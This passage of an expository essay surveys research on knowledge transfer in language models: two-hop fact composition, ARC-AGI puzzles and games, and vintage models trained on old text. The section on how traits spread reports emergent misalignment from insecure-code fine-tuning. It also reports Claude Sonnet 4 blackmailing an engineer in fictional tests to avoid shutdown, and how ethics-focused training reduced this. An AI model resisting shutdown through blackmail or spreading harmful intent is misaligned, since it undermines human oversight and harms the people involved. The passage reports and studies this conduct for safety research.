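Llama did better when each training document contained both facts about Russ and Hay, answering some of the questions without a chain of thought. Its accuracy fell as the researchers put facts about other couples between the two, and with ten other couples it was back at chance. Llama also had some success without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the facts, mixed in with those of ten other chains. Learning from a shared document may involve no reasoning, though. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model may simply learn to associate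 Russ with Showing because the two names occur near each other.

Another experiment avoids this problem by combining an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught Llama that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Llama recalled the new facts more than 99 percent of the time and the real ones about 65 percent of the time. Without a chain of thought, it answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions, a little under a third of what its knowledge would have allowed. No training document could have linked the fictional person to Scala's creator, so Llama must have combined the facts itself.

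### Why the second step fails

Information moves through a network's layers in one direction. If the network stores the first fact in a late layer and the second in an early one, it identifies Hay too late to look up where Hay was born. Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama and the second facts into higher ones, but accuracy stayed at chance. A wrong order also could not explain a complete failure, because even facts scattered at random should be in the right order about half the time.

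In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a more convincing cause by training a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented symbols. The training data contained every fact on its own, along with two-hop questions built from some of the facts. After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had been part of a two-hop question in training, whether or not the first fact had. When the second fact had only appeared on its own, the model stayed near chance.

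By the fifth layer, the model had identified the middle item, B, and the upper layers had to use B to look up the second fact. They had never learned to do this, because when the model trained on that fact by itself, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only passed it to the output. Zhang and colleagues checked this by fitting a linear function to the upper layers. The function reproduced the layers' effect almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-hop questions.

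This may explain why putting facts in the right layers didn't help Llama. The higher layers learned about Hay from sentences that contained the word "Hay", but in a two-hop question they receive only the network's internal result from the first step. Balesni and colleagues had similarly suggested that a representation suited to producing the word "Hay" may be unsuited to looking up facts about Hay.

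Zhang and colleagues then changed the network to run the same four layers twice, feeding the output of the first run into the second. The layers that looked up the first fact could now look up the second as well, and the model learned to answer every kind of two-hop question in the test. The limit therefore comes from the standard design, and a fairly small change removes it in a small model.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí et al., 2026) found much the same pattern in ordinary English. The researchers pretrained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models recalled 97 percent of single facts but answered only about 1 percent of two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born. The researchers then added two-hop statements about some of the people to the pretraining data, trying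 nine mixtures of formats. The best mixture raised accuracy on new questions about those people to 76 percent. For people who appeared only in plain biographies, accuracy never rose above 2 percent.

The kind of statement mattered too. Statements that left the friend out helped, perhaps because they were closer to the test questions, but statements that named the friend didn't help on their own. Practice on two-step questions therefore didn't give these models a general ability to reason in two steps.

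The same pattern could explain why Llama succeeded with Scala, a result that Balesni and colleagues found surprising. Web text refers to Scala in many indirect ways, so pretraining probably gave Llama practice in using facts about it as a second step. If so, models should combine widely discussed facts more easily than an obscure result from a single paper. That would be a problem for scientific discovery, because the most useful missing links may involve findings that few people have discussed.

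The layer-by-layer account may not apply fully to larger models. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the assumption that large models complete each step in order as information moves up through the layers.

### Larger and newer models

Balesni and colleagues also tested 19 leading models on real facts, with questions such as who founded a certain band's record label. They counted only questions for which a model knew both facts. Without a chain of thought, the models did worse, and many scored zero on most types of question. This gap may shrink as models grow. The newest models tested date from early 2025.

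A model can answer such questions correctly without combining the facts. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, it might say the United States only because her name often appears near those words. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues exclude questions whose first item (here, Johansson) and answer might have appeared together in training.

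Combining facts in one pass can be hard even when the prompt contains them. *Physics of Language Models* (November 2026) describes a test with seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and the last is the question. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50 percent, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. Other network designs did no better than guessing.

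A trillion tokens is little by current standards. Llama 3, which did better than chance with facts in the prompt, trained on about 15 times as much. None of these experiments measures what the strongest models of late 2026 can do in a single pass. Those models normally reason in writing before they answer, and Balesni and colleagues left reasoning models out of their comparison because it isn't always possible to turn the reasoning off.

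### Traits can spread further than facts

Fine-tuning can also change a model's general behaviour, sometimes far outside the subject of the training data. Betley and colleagues described the best-known case, emergent misalignment, in 2025. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so something like bad intent seems to have spread.

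A trait may spread more easily than a link between facts because the model doesn't have to look up a particular fact to express it. One change in disposition makes thousands of training examples easier to predict, just as one location accounted for thousands of distances to City 50337. But linking Russ to Showing doesn't help a model predict either of the two facts it is training on.

Developers would like to spread good traits in the same way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked with Claude Sonnet 4. This Anthropic model sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often it misbehaved on three such tests after different kinds of fine-tuning.

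| Fine-tuning data | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that discuss ethics and values | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final revision of the answers | 19% |

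The advice resembled the tests much less than the other examples did, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. Training on it worked as well with a small fraction of the data, and also produced the best results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. Training on close copies of the tests improved the test scores without a matching improvement on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than demonstrating it. The last row shows how much the results depend on the quality of the answers. That row omits the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

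In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical fine-tuning, but the models adopted different values because they had first trained on different documents about how they should behave. Models can therefore combine information from documents with later training, at least when the information is about their own behaviour.

Despite these successes, traits don't spread dependably. Jack Lindsey, in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly, but developers still can't predict well which training will do so.

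### What writing and searching can add

For chains like the one from Russ to Showing, written reasoning solves most of the problem. Once the model has written "Hay", that word enters the network at the bottom layer, as it would in a question about Hay, and the model only has to recall a single fact for the second step. Searching helps in a similar way, because a retrieved document puts a fact into the prompt, where even GPT-3 could reverse it. So a model that fails to join two literatures in a single pass may still join them if it can take notes and look things up.

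A two-hop question, however, specifies which steps to take. A scientist who asks how to treat a disease can't tell the model to consider a particular enzyme, because the scientist doesn't yet know that the enzyme matters. The model generates each word of a chain of thought in a single pass through the network, so it must still get from the disease to the enzyme in one step before it can write the enzyme's name. If the papers it trained on always mention the enzyme before the disease, the reversal curse could make even that step difficult.

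Trying many possibilities can partly make up for this. If every idea leads to 100 others, any starting point has 10,000 two-step chains, and a model can write out many of them. Whether this produces discoveries depends on how much work it takes to tell good chains from bad ones, and testing a single link between a drug and a disease may take months in the laboratory.

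## Puzzles and games made to be unfamiliar

Researchers can control what a small model learns by training it on invented facts, but they can't retrain the leading commercial models for every experiment. Instead, they can give those models problems that need almost no knowledge and, ideally, resemble nothing in the training data. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the best-known tests of this kind, called ARC-AGI.

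### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a high score at a board game is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can train a system to whatever level of skill the game requires. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it needed, and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same score, the one that needed fewer examples is more intelligent.

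Strong transfer would be one way to learn efficiently, but Chollet's tests leave a system little to carry over beyond basic ideas that children have by about age four, such as objects, inside and outside, and small numbers.

### One puzzle, step by step

Each puzzle in the first test, ARC-AGI-1, shows about three pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change. The solver then gets a new "before" grid and two attempts to produce the "after" grid with every cell correct.

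Suppose the first pair starts with a red four-cell shape on the left and a blue two-cell shape on the right, and ends with only the red shape, resting on the bottom row. The rule might be to keep the red shape, the left one or the larger one. In the second pair, a red three-cell shape is on the left and a green five-cell shape is on the right, and only the green one remains, which rules out keeping the red shape or the left one. A third pair has three shapes, and only the largest remains. The test grid contains a yellow six-cell shape among several smaller ones, so the solver should erase the smaller shapes and drop the yellow one to the bottom.

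Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) mentions ARC-AGI-1 rules such as moving objects as if by gravity and removing everything but the largest structure. Each puzzle has its own rule, so knowing one answer shouldn't help with the next. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent.

### How models learned to solve the grids

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles with a program that tried a huge number of combinations of hand-written operations. The best score in the 2024 competition, 53.5 percent, came from test-time training, in which a model briefly fine-tunes itself on each puzzle's examples before answering. OpenAI's o1 and o3 then showed that a long chain of thought could also work. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5 percent, according to The Decoder's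 *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the first test but longer and more complicated rules. People take about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on the first test, and at least two untrained people solved each puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of that year's competition scored 24 percent at $0.20 per puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 percent at $0.81. With software from Poetiq that had the model repeatedly check and revise its solutions, it scored 54 percent at $31. The software made each puzzle 38 times as expensive without teaching the model anything new, and it could work only because solutions can be checked automatically against the example pairs.

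Later systems soon beat these scores too. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored above 90 percent on both tests, at a cost per task that Alberto calls negligible in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. In the competition results announced on 4 December, four teams passed 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2 with open systems that run offline, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, scored 91.25 percent.

Some of this progress came from practice on very similar puzzles. The 2025 winners relied heavily on synthetic puzzles. A developer can also have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, repeating the process millions of times. Chollet and colleagues believe something like this happened with the leading commercial models, whether or not the developers intended it. Their evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of plain numbers, wrote in its reasoning that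 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the test nor any colours. The model had evidently trained on ARC material, though they can't say how much this raised its score.

This kind of practice turns a test of far transfer into a test of near transfer. Cognizant's own model has only 75 million parameters and was trained on nothing but ARC data, yet practice alone was enough for it to solve about 76 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It scored about 17 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

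### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with 135 short games, 110 of them private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can take a few actions, but gets no instructions or stated goal. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. Their designers also made the private games different from the public ones so that practice on the public set would help less.

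The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level,

score = [min(1.15, h/a)]²

where h is the number of actions a fairly efficient person took and a is the number the model took. If the person needed 10 actions and the model needed 100, the model scores 1 percent for that level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, finishing only the first at human speed earns one fifteenth of the marks, or 6.7 percent. When the test appeared, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent, so it was usually either failing the deliberately easy first level or finishing it very slowly.

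*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, states that people can solve all of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The average person would score well below 100 percent.

Scores rose very steeply over the next few months. The table gives scores on the semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models.

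| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard set-up | With earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

The December figures are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard set-up, a model can keep notes it writes for itself but loses its hidden reasoning after every action. OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep that reasoning and summarize older material instead of losing it. With those settings, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Chollet accepts such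 settings if they are available to every customer and were not developed for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent at the lowest reasoning setting with its earlier work preserved, but 62.7 percent at the highest setting without that work. A person playing these games remembers the previous move, so the scores with memory seem the fairer comparison with people.

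Memory doesn't explain the difference between models in the same set-up, though. The foundation attributes Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning, and both Opus 5 and Astra wrote out the rules of games in a kind of algebra. Another possible cause is practice on similar games, since Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. The Decoder cites a private set of puzzle games called Witness, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. These results are what one would expect from practice on a genre of game, although they don't show what Anthropic trained on.

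GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded. Astra's best run cost roughly $340 per game, compared with a fee of about $13 per game for human testers. The action count leaves out what Astra learned in training, which Chollet's definition includes, so the result doesn't establish that Astra learns as efficiently as a person.

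### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Researchers can also change one rule of a task that a model does well. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) did this with 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming and chess. One was addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. To add 35 and 47, a solver adds 5 and 7 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so they write 3 and carry 1. They then add 3, 4 and 1 to get 8. The answer is 83, compared with 82 in ordinary arithmetic.

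GPT-4 and the other models of the time did much worse on the changed tasks than on the usual ones, though generally better than chance. Separate questions checked whether they had understood the new rule. The models also tended to do better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. If they had learned addition as a general method, the base should have mattered little. What they had learned was apparently partly general and partly tied to the cases they had seen most often.

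Base-9 arithmetic is a much weaker test of today's models, because a model that can run code can convert the numbers exactly. The Witness result is closer to a current version of the experiment and shows a similar pattern, though only for one model on two games.

### The dispute over analogy

The debate over whether language models can reason by analogy also centres on changed rules. Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave GPT-3 the radiation problem, and in the same study they tested it on letter puzzles similar to those Stevenson and colleagues later gave to children, and on grids of digits with one entry missing. GPT-3 did as well as college students or better on both the puzzles and the grids, without training on either.

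Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that it relied on having seen the alphabet, and strings like these, many times. They gave people and three GPT models the same kind of problem with some letters of the alphabet in a new order, or with symbols in place of letters. The prompt showed the new alphabet in full. People still did well, but the models' accuracy fell sharply. In later work, Lewis and Mitchell found a similar drop on the digit grids when the missing entry was not in its usual last position.

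Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the new alphabets test more than analogy. To find the letter after "k" in an unfamiliar order, a solver has to locate "k" in a list and count along it, and language models were bad at counting. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did.

The reply is partly convincing. It suggests that GPT-4 could often identify the relation but failed to apply it, which is a smaller fault than not identifying it. But the people in the experiment had no code to help them, and someone who wants to use a model in a new field will care whether the whole process works. The models involved are also old. The leading models of late 2026 are unlikely to fail on shuffled alphabets, given the scores on ARC-AGI-1, which also requires inferring a rule from a few examples.

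Both sides also presented the two cases together, so neither tested whether a model would notice a connection on its own. Noticing the connection was the hard part for Gick and Holyoak's students.

### When varied practice becomes general

If practice on similar problems explains some of these scores, it matters whether enough varied practice can produce a general skill. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, studied this using tasks simple enough that they could measure how different any two are. Each task is a hidden list of ten numbers, w, that turns an input list x into an output:

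y = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_10·x_10

With lists of two numbers, if w is (0.6, 0.8) and x is (1, 2), then y is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. A small transformer is given a prompt with up to 50 inputs and the output for each one except the last, which it has to predict. To do this well for any task, it has to work out w by in-context learning.

Every w has length 1, so it is just a direction in space, and the angle between two directions measures how different the tasks are. Goddard and colleagues trained one transformer on tasks within 15 degrees of a fixed direction, another on tasks within 30 degrees, and so on up to 180, which includes every possible task. They then tested each transformer on tasks in all directions.

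Transformers trained on a range narrower than about 120 degrees did well only inside that range. Those trained on a wider range did about equally well on every task, including those pointing almost the opposite way from the centre of their training range. The change was fairly abrupt, and it came at the same angle whether the network had two layers or ten. When there were too few different training tasks, the networks memorized them and failed on new tasks even within the range.

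The specialized solution assumes that w is close to the directions seen in training. When the prompt contains only a few examples, this assumption makes it more accurate than least squares, the standard statistical method for such problems, but it causes errors when w lies outside the training range. The general solution performs much like least squares, which assumes nothing about where w lies. A predictor that made perfect use of the training range would never estimate a w outside it, so these transformers generalize only because they use that range imperfectly.

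With a threshold near 120 degrees, the transformer had to train on most of the possible tasks before it could handle the rest. In ten dimensions, about 94 percent of all directions lie within 120 degrees of a given one, and training on tasks within 90 degrees, which is half of all possible tasks, was not enough. In three dimensions the threshold was also near 120 degrees, but that covers only 75 percent of directions, so the share of tasks covered doesn't determine where the switch happens.

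All the tasks also had the same form. Goddard and colleagues cite other experiments in which transformers largely failed when the relation between input and output changed after training, even if their training had been varied. By analogy, millions of generated grid puzzles could teach a model a general method for grid puzzles. Learning a method that also works in chemistry would be a much larger step.

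### What a test without knowledge can show

Because the ARC-AGI tests exclude knowledge, a system can do well on them without having any to transfer. CompressARC, a 2025 competition entry with 76,000 parameters, starts from random weights on each puzzle and learns from that puzzle alone. It solves 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Cognizant's model was also trained without any English text. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle, and ARC Prize conceded in 2024 that many of the first puzzles gave little useful information about general intelligence.

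A model can also score low on unfamiliar puzzles and still do far more with real knowledge than the score suggests. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI had already used it to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines.

Chollet and colleagues take the gap between models and people as evidence that a model reasons well only in fields its training covered, while human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. Their claim about models fits the evidence on logic puzzles and tables, where models gained little from training on other subjects, but their claim about people is hard to reconcile with research on experts such as the neurologists who do badly on heart cases. Even if both claims are right, they don't rule out transfer between two fields with large literatures, since a model's training would have covered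 both.

The games do test one skill a scientist needs to bring an idea into a new field, which is learning how that field works from limited experience. But everything relevant to a game is on the screen, while the idea that solves a problem in medicine might be in any of millions of papers. It is also unclear how well a model can apply a rule learned in one puzzle to a different setting. *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a model that solves an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can reuse the rule in closely related ones.

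The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a model to form new ideas as well as apply known ones. That would bring the series closer to problems where connecting fields might help, but only if the tasks let a model draw on what it knows.

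## Models trained only on old texts

The ARC-AGI tests avoid contamination by leaving out nearly everything a model might have learned in training, which also leaves it little to transfer. Researchers can instead test a vintage model, which is trained only on text written before a chosen date. It can learn a good deal about physics, law and cookery from that text, which should contain nothing discovered after the cutoff. If a model trained on text up to 1930 solves a problem that nobody posed until 1990, it can't be repeating a published answer.

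Telling a modern model to ignore later events is a poor substitute for training one only on old texts. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. For example, a model asked for investment advice as of 1928 might be wary of shares without mentioning the crash of 1929.

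### talkie and its modern twin

The best-known vintage model is talkie. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a transformer with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of text, nearly all in English and from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States.

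Levine and colleagues also trained a twin of talkie on modern web pages, with the same design and amount of compute, to tell whether a low score came from the age of the text or the size of the model. On average talkie scored lower than its twin, though the two were similar on basic language understanding and numeracy. On tests of knowledge, removing the questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved the gap. They suspect that the remaining differences come from badly transcribed text and a different mix of subjects.

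### Learning Python from a few examples

Nobody had built a digital computer in 1930, so Python is about as unfamiliar to talkie as a written language can be. Levine and colleagues tested a series of vintage models and matching models trained on web text on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Each prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, followed by a new problem. The score was pass@100, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts is correct. A model with a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt would get credit for a problem 63 percent of the time.

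The vintage models still did dramatically worse than their twins trained on web text, which included code. The published chart's axis ends at 25 percent, so even the web-trained models solved only a minority of the problems. The vintage models improved slowly but steadily with scale. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt. Levine and colleagues say the ability is still far from notable.

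Their best example involves a cipher that moves every letter five places along the alphabet. The prompt contained the encoding function, which numbers the letters from 0 to 25, adds 5 and takes the remainder after dividing by 26. For example, "y" is number 24, and 24 + 5 = 29, which leaves a remainder of 3, so "y" becomes "d". The task was to write the decoder, and talkie copied the encoder with one character changed, so that it subtracted 5 instead of adding it. For "d", 3 − 5 = −2, which Python's remainder operation turns into 24, or "y" again.

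Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that talkie understands inverse functions. They may be right, and talkie may even have transferred the idea from old books, since shift ciphers go back to Julius Caesar. But the line contains only three plus or minus signs. A model that copied the encoder and flipped one of them at random would be right a third of the time, and talkie had 100 attempts. Counting how often it changed each of the three signs would help distinguish understanding from luck.

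Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, points out that a clever person from the 1930s could learn Python without difficulty, and concludes that talkie can't really do so. The comparison is a little unfair, because the person would have weeks of lessons and practice, while talkie had a handful of examples and no change to its weights.

In a later experiment, reported in May 2026 in *talkie-1930-coder*, the independent developer ricdomolm fine-tuned talkie on 100,000 recorded sessions of software engineering and tested it on 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems from open-source Python projects. It solved between 16 and 23 tasks in each of five runs, or 4.48 percent on average. The web-trained twin solved 5.75 percent after the same fine-tuning. Web pretraining therefore added only about six solved tasks, and the scores varied enough between runs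 that part of this difference may be chance.

The result fits the Python scaling law, in which pretraining matters less as the amount of data from the target field grows. The tasks may also have been too hard for either model, which would hide a larger difference. The experiment can't show that training on old books helped talkie to program. Showing that would require a third copy, fine-tuned in the same way from random weights.

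### How later knowledge gets in

Levine and colleagues' own vintage model, talkie, is contaminated, although they describe such models as free of contamination by construction. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. It also contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the training text with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but it did not remove all the text containing these facts.

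Newer text usually enters the training data inside an old book. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book whose 1960 edition has an updated preface. Editors also add footnotes long after a text was written, and library catalogues contain wrong dates.

A leak can be hard to detect by questioning the model. When asked whether a second world war was coming, talkie answered that it was unlikely because the madness of 1914 to 1918 had passed. Someone who asked only that question would have concluded that the cutoff had worked.

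A more systematic check measures how surprising a model finds descriptions of historical events. The unit is bits per byte:

surprise = −ln(probability of the description) / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

This is the ordinary training loss, converted to bits and divided by the length of the text. For talkie, the average over nearly 5,000 events rises after 1930, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. The rise shows that most later history is unfamiliar to talkie, but a few leaked facts would hardly change the average.

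How much leaked modern text matters depends on the test. A preface about the United Nations does not help a model write Python. A test of whether a model can discover relativity is much easier to invalidate, because a single modern introduction to a Victorian physics book could contain the answer.

### Scanning errors and modern judges

All text from before 1931 started out on paper, and the programs that convert scanned pages to text make many mistakes. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions did only 30 percent as well, for the same compute, as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic clean-up raised this to 70 percent. Newer transcription systems built on AI models are more accurate but sometimes insert modern facts, so developers have to weigh fewer errors against the risk of adding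 modern knowledge to the training data. Older systems also struggle with complicated page layouts, so the equations in physics papers probably contain more errors than the prose.

Modern knowledge can also enter when developers teach a vintage model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues began with questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie towards the ones Claude preferred. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in the numbered lists of modern web articles after this process. A modern model that rated answers about light or gravity might similarly steer a vintage model towards relativity, even if no modern text had entered the training data.

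Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took more precautions with TypewriterLM, released in June 2026 and described in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained it on 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913, going through them about two and a half times. Nearly 98 percent of the text comes from books in Harvard's library. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits, which had caused trouble before. An earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

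The conversational stage of TypewriterLM's training used only answers whose words came from a passage published before 1914, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude wrote the first 1,000 questions for these answers, and people checked them. A version of TypewriterLM then learned to write questions and produced most of the rest. This method leaves much less room for modern ideas, although a modern model still helped choose which examples to keep.

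### How capable the vintage models are

Luo and colleagues also compared several vintage models with two modern ones on three multiple-choice tests. Two consist of school science questions, and in the third the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a description of an everyday situation. A model that guessed at random would score about 25 percent on each.

| Model | Training text | Parameters | Easier science | Harder science | Everyday situations |
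|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 22.0% | 25.9% |
| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | up to 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

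Some questions cover things nobody knew in 1900, which is unfair to the older models, but the scores are very low even allowing for that. GPT-2 XL has an eighth as many parameters as talkie and still comes close to it on two of the three tests. The three vintage models with the earliest cutoffs score at or near chance on the harder science questions.

Training on old text also does not guarantee a good grasp of the past. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent earlier periods, found that talkie struggled even to fill gaps in a text when it had to write the answer itself. Recent reasoning models scored above 90 percent on gap-filling and knowledge questions. When asked to write a passage that might have appeared at the time, talkie did better than other open models and GPT-4o, but it was only moderately good at matching the style of a particular decade.

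### The Einstein test

The most ambitious use of a vintage model would be to test whether it could make a great discovery that came after its cutoff. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested testing whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis regards this as a test of general AI, according to 张 (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report on a *Nature* feature.

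*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general version, in which an AI system tries to rediscover known breakthroughs such as relativity, evolution or quantum mechanics. The system can also request experiments that scientists of the period could have carried out. This seems a sensible addition, because choosing what to measure is a large part of science.

A cutoff at the end of 1911 makes the test easier in one respect. In 1907 Einstein published the central physical idea, that a person in a closed lift can't tell whether gravity is pulling them down or the lift is accelerating upwards. His 1911 paper used this idea to predict that gravity bends light. A model could be trained on both papers if its training text included German, which the English collections used to train talkie and TypewriterLM mostly leave out.

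Einstein still lacked the mathematics. In 1912 his old friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, pointed out that Bernhard Riemann and others had already worked out a geometry of curved spaces. General relativity therefore depended on applying an idea from pure geometry to gravity, and Einstein needed a hint to do it, much like the students who had read about the general and the fortress. A good version of the test would pose the problem once without Grossmann's hint and once with it.

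### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has already tried something like this with a much smaller model, Machina Mirabilis, which has 3.3 billion parameters and learned only from text written before 1900. It appears as GPT-1900 in the comparison by Luo and colleagues. Hla hoped it would arrive at quantum mechanics and at special and general relativity. 张 reports that Hla gave it descriptions of effects that physicists of the time could observe, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about the lift.

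Most of the model's answers failed, imitating the language of old physics books without connecting the ideas. The most promising one, about the photoelectric effect, was that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. This resembles the photon, the particle of light that Einstein proposed in 1905, but it leaves out the relation needed to explain the effect. Each packet of light carries an energy E = hν, where ν is the frequency of the light and h is a constant, so dim violet light can free electrons from a metal when bright red light can't.

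The idea of pulses wasn't new in 1900 either. Newton had thought of light as a stream of particles, and in the late 1890s the physicist George Stokes explained X-rays as irregular pulses in the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Machina Mirabilis may have been repeating Stokes's idea. Any person or AI model grading such an answer today knows how physics developed after 1900 and can easily interpret a vague sentence as describing photons. To guard against this, graders could require a prediction that differs from those of the older theories, or compare the answer with the closest passages in the training text.

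The failures are weak evidence about language models in general. Hla's model scored slightly below chance on the harder school science questions, so there was little reason to expect it to discover relativity. The lift experiment is more informative. Hla gave the model one of Einstein's main insights and it still made no progress, so lacking that insight wasn't its only problem.

### Whether language models can make the jump

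In *LLMs can’t jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that size is not the main problem. The paper starts from a diagram Einstein drew in a letter to Maurice Solovine. In it, a scientist jumps from sense experience to a set of axioms, deduces their consequences, and checks those against experience.

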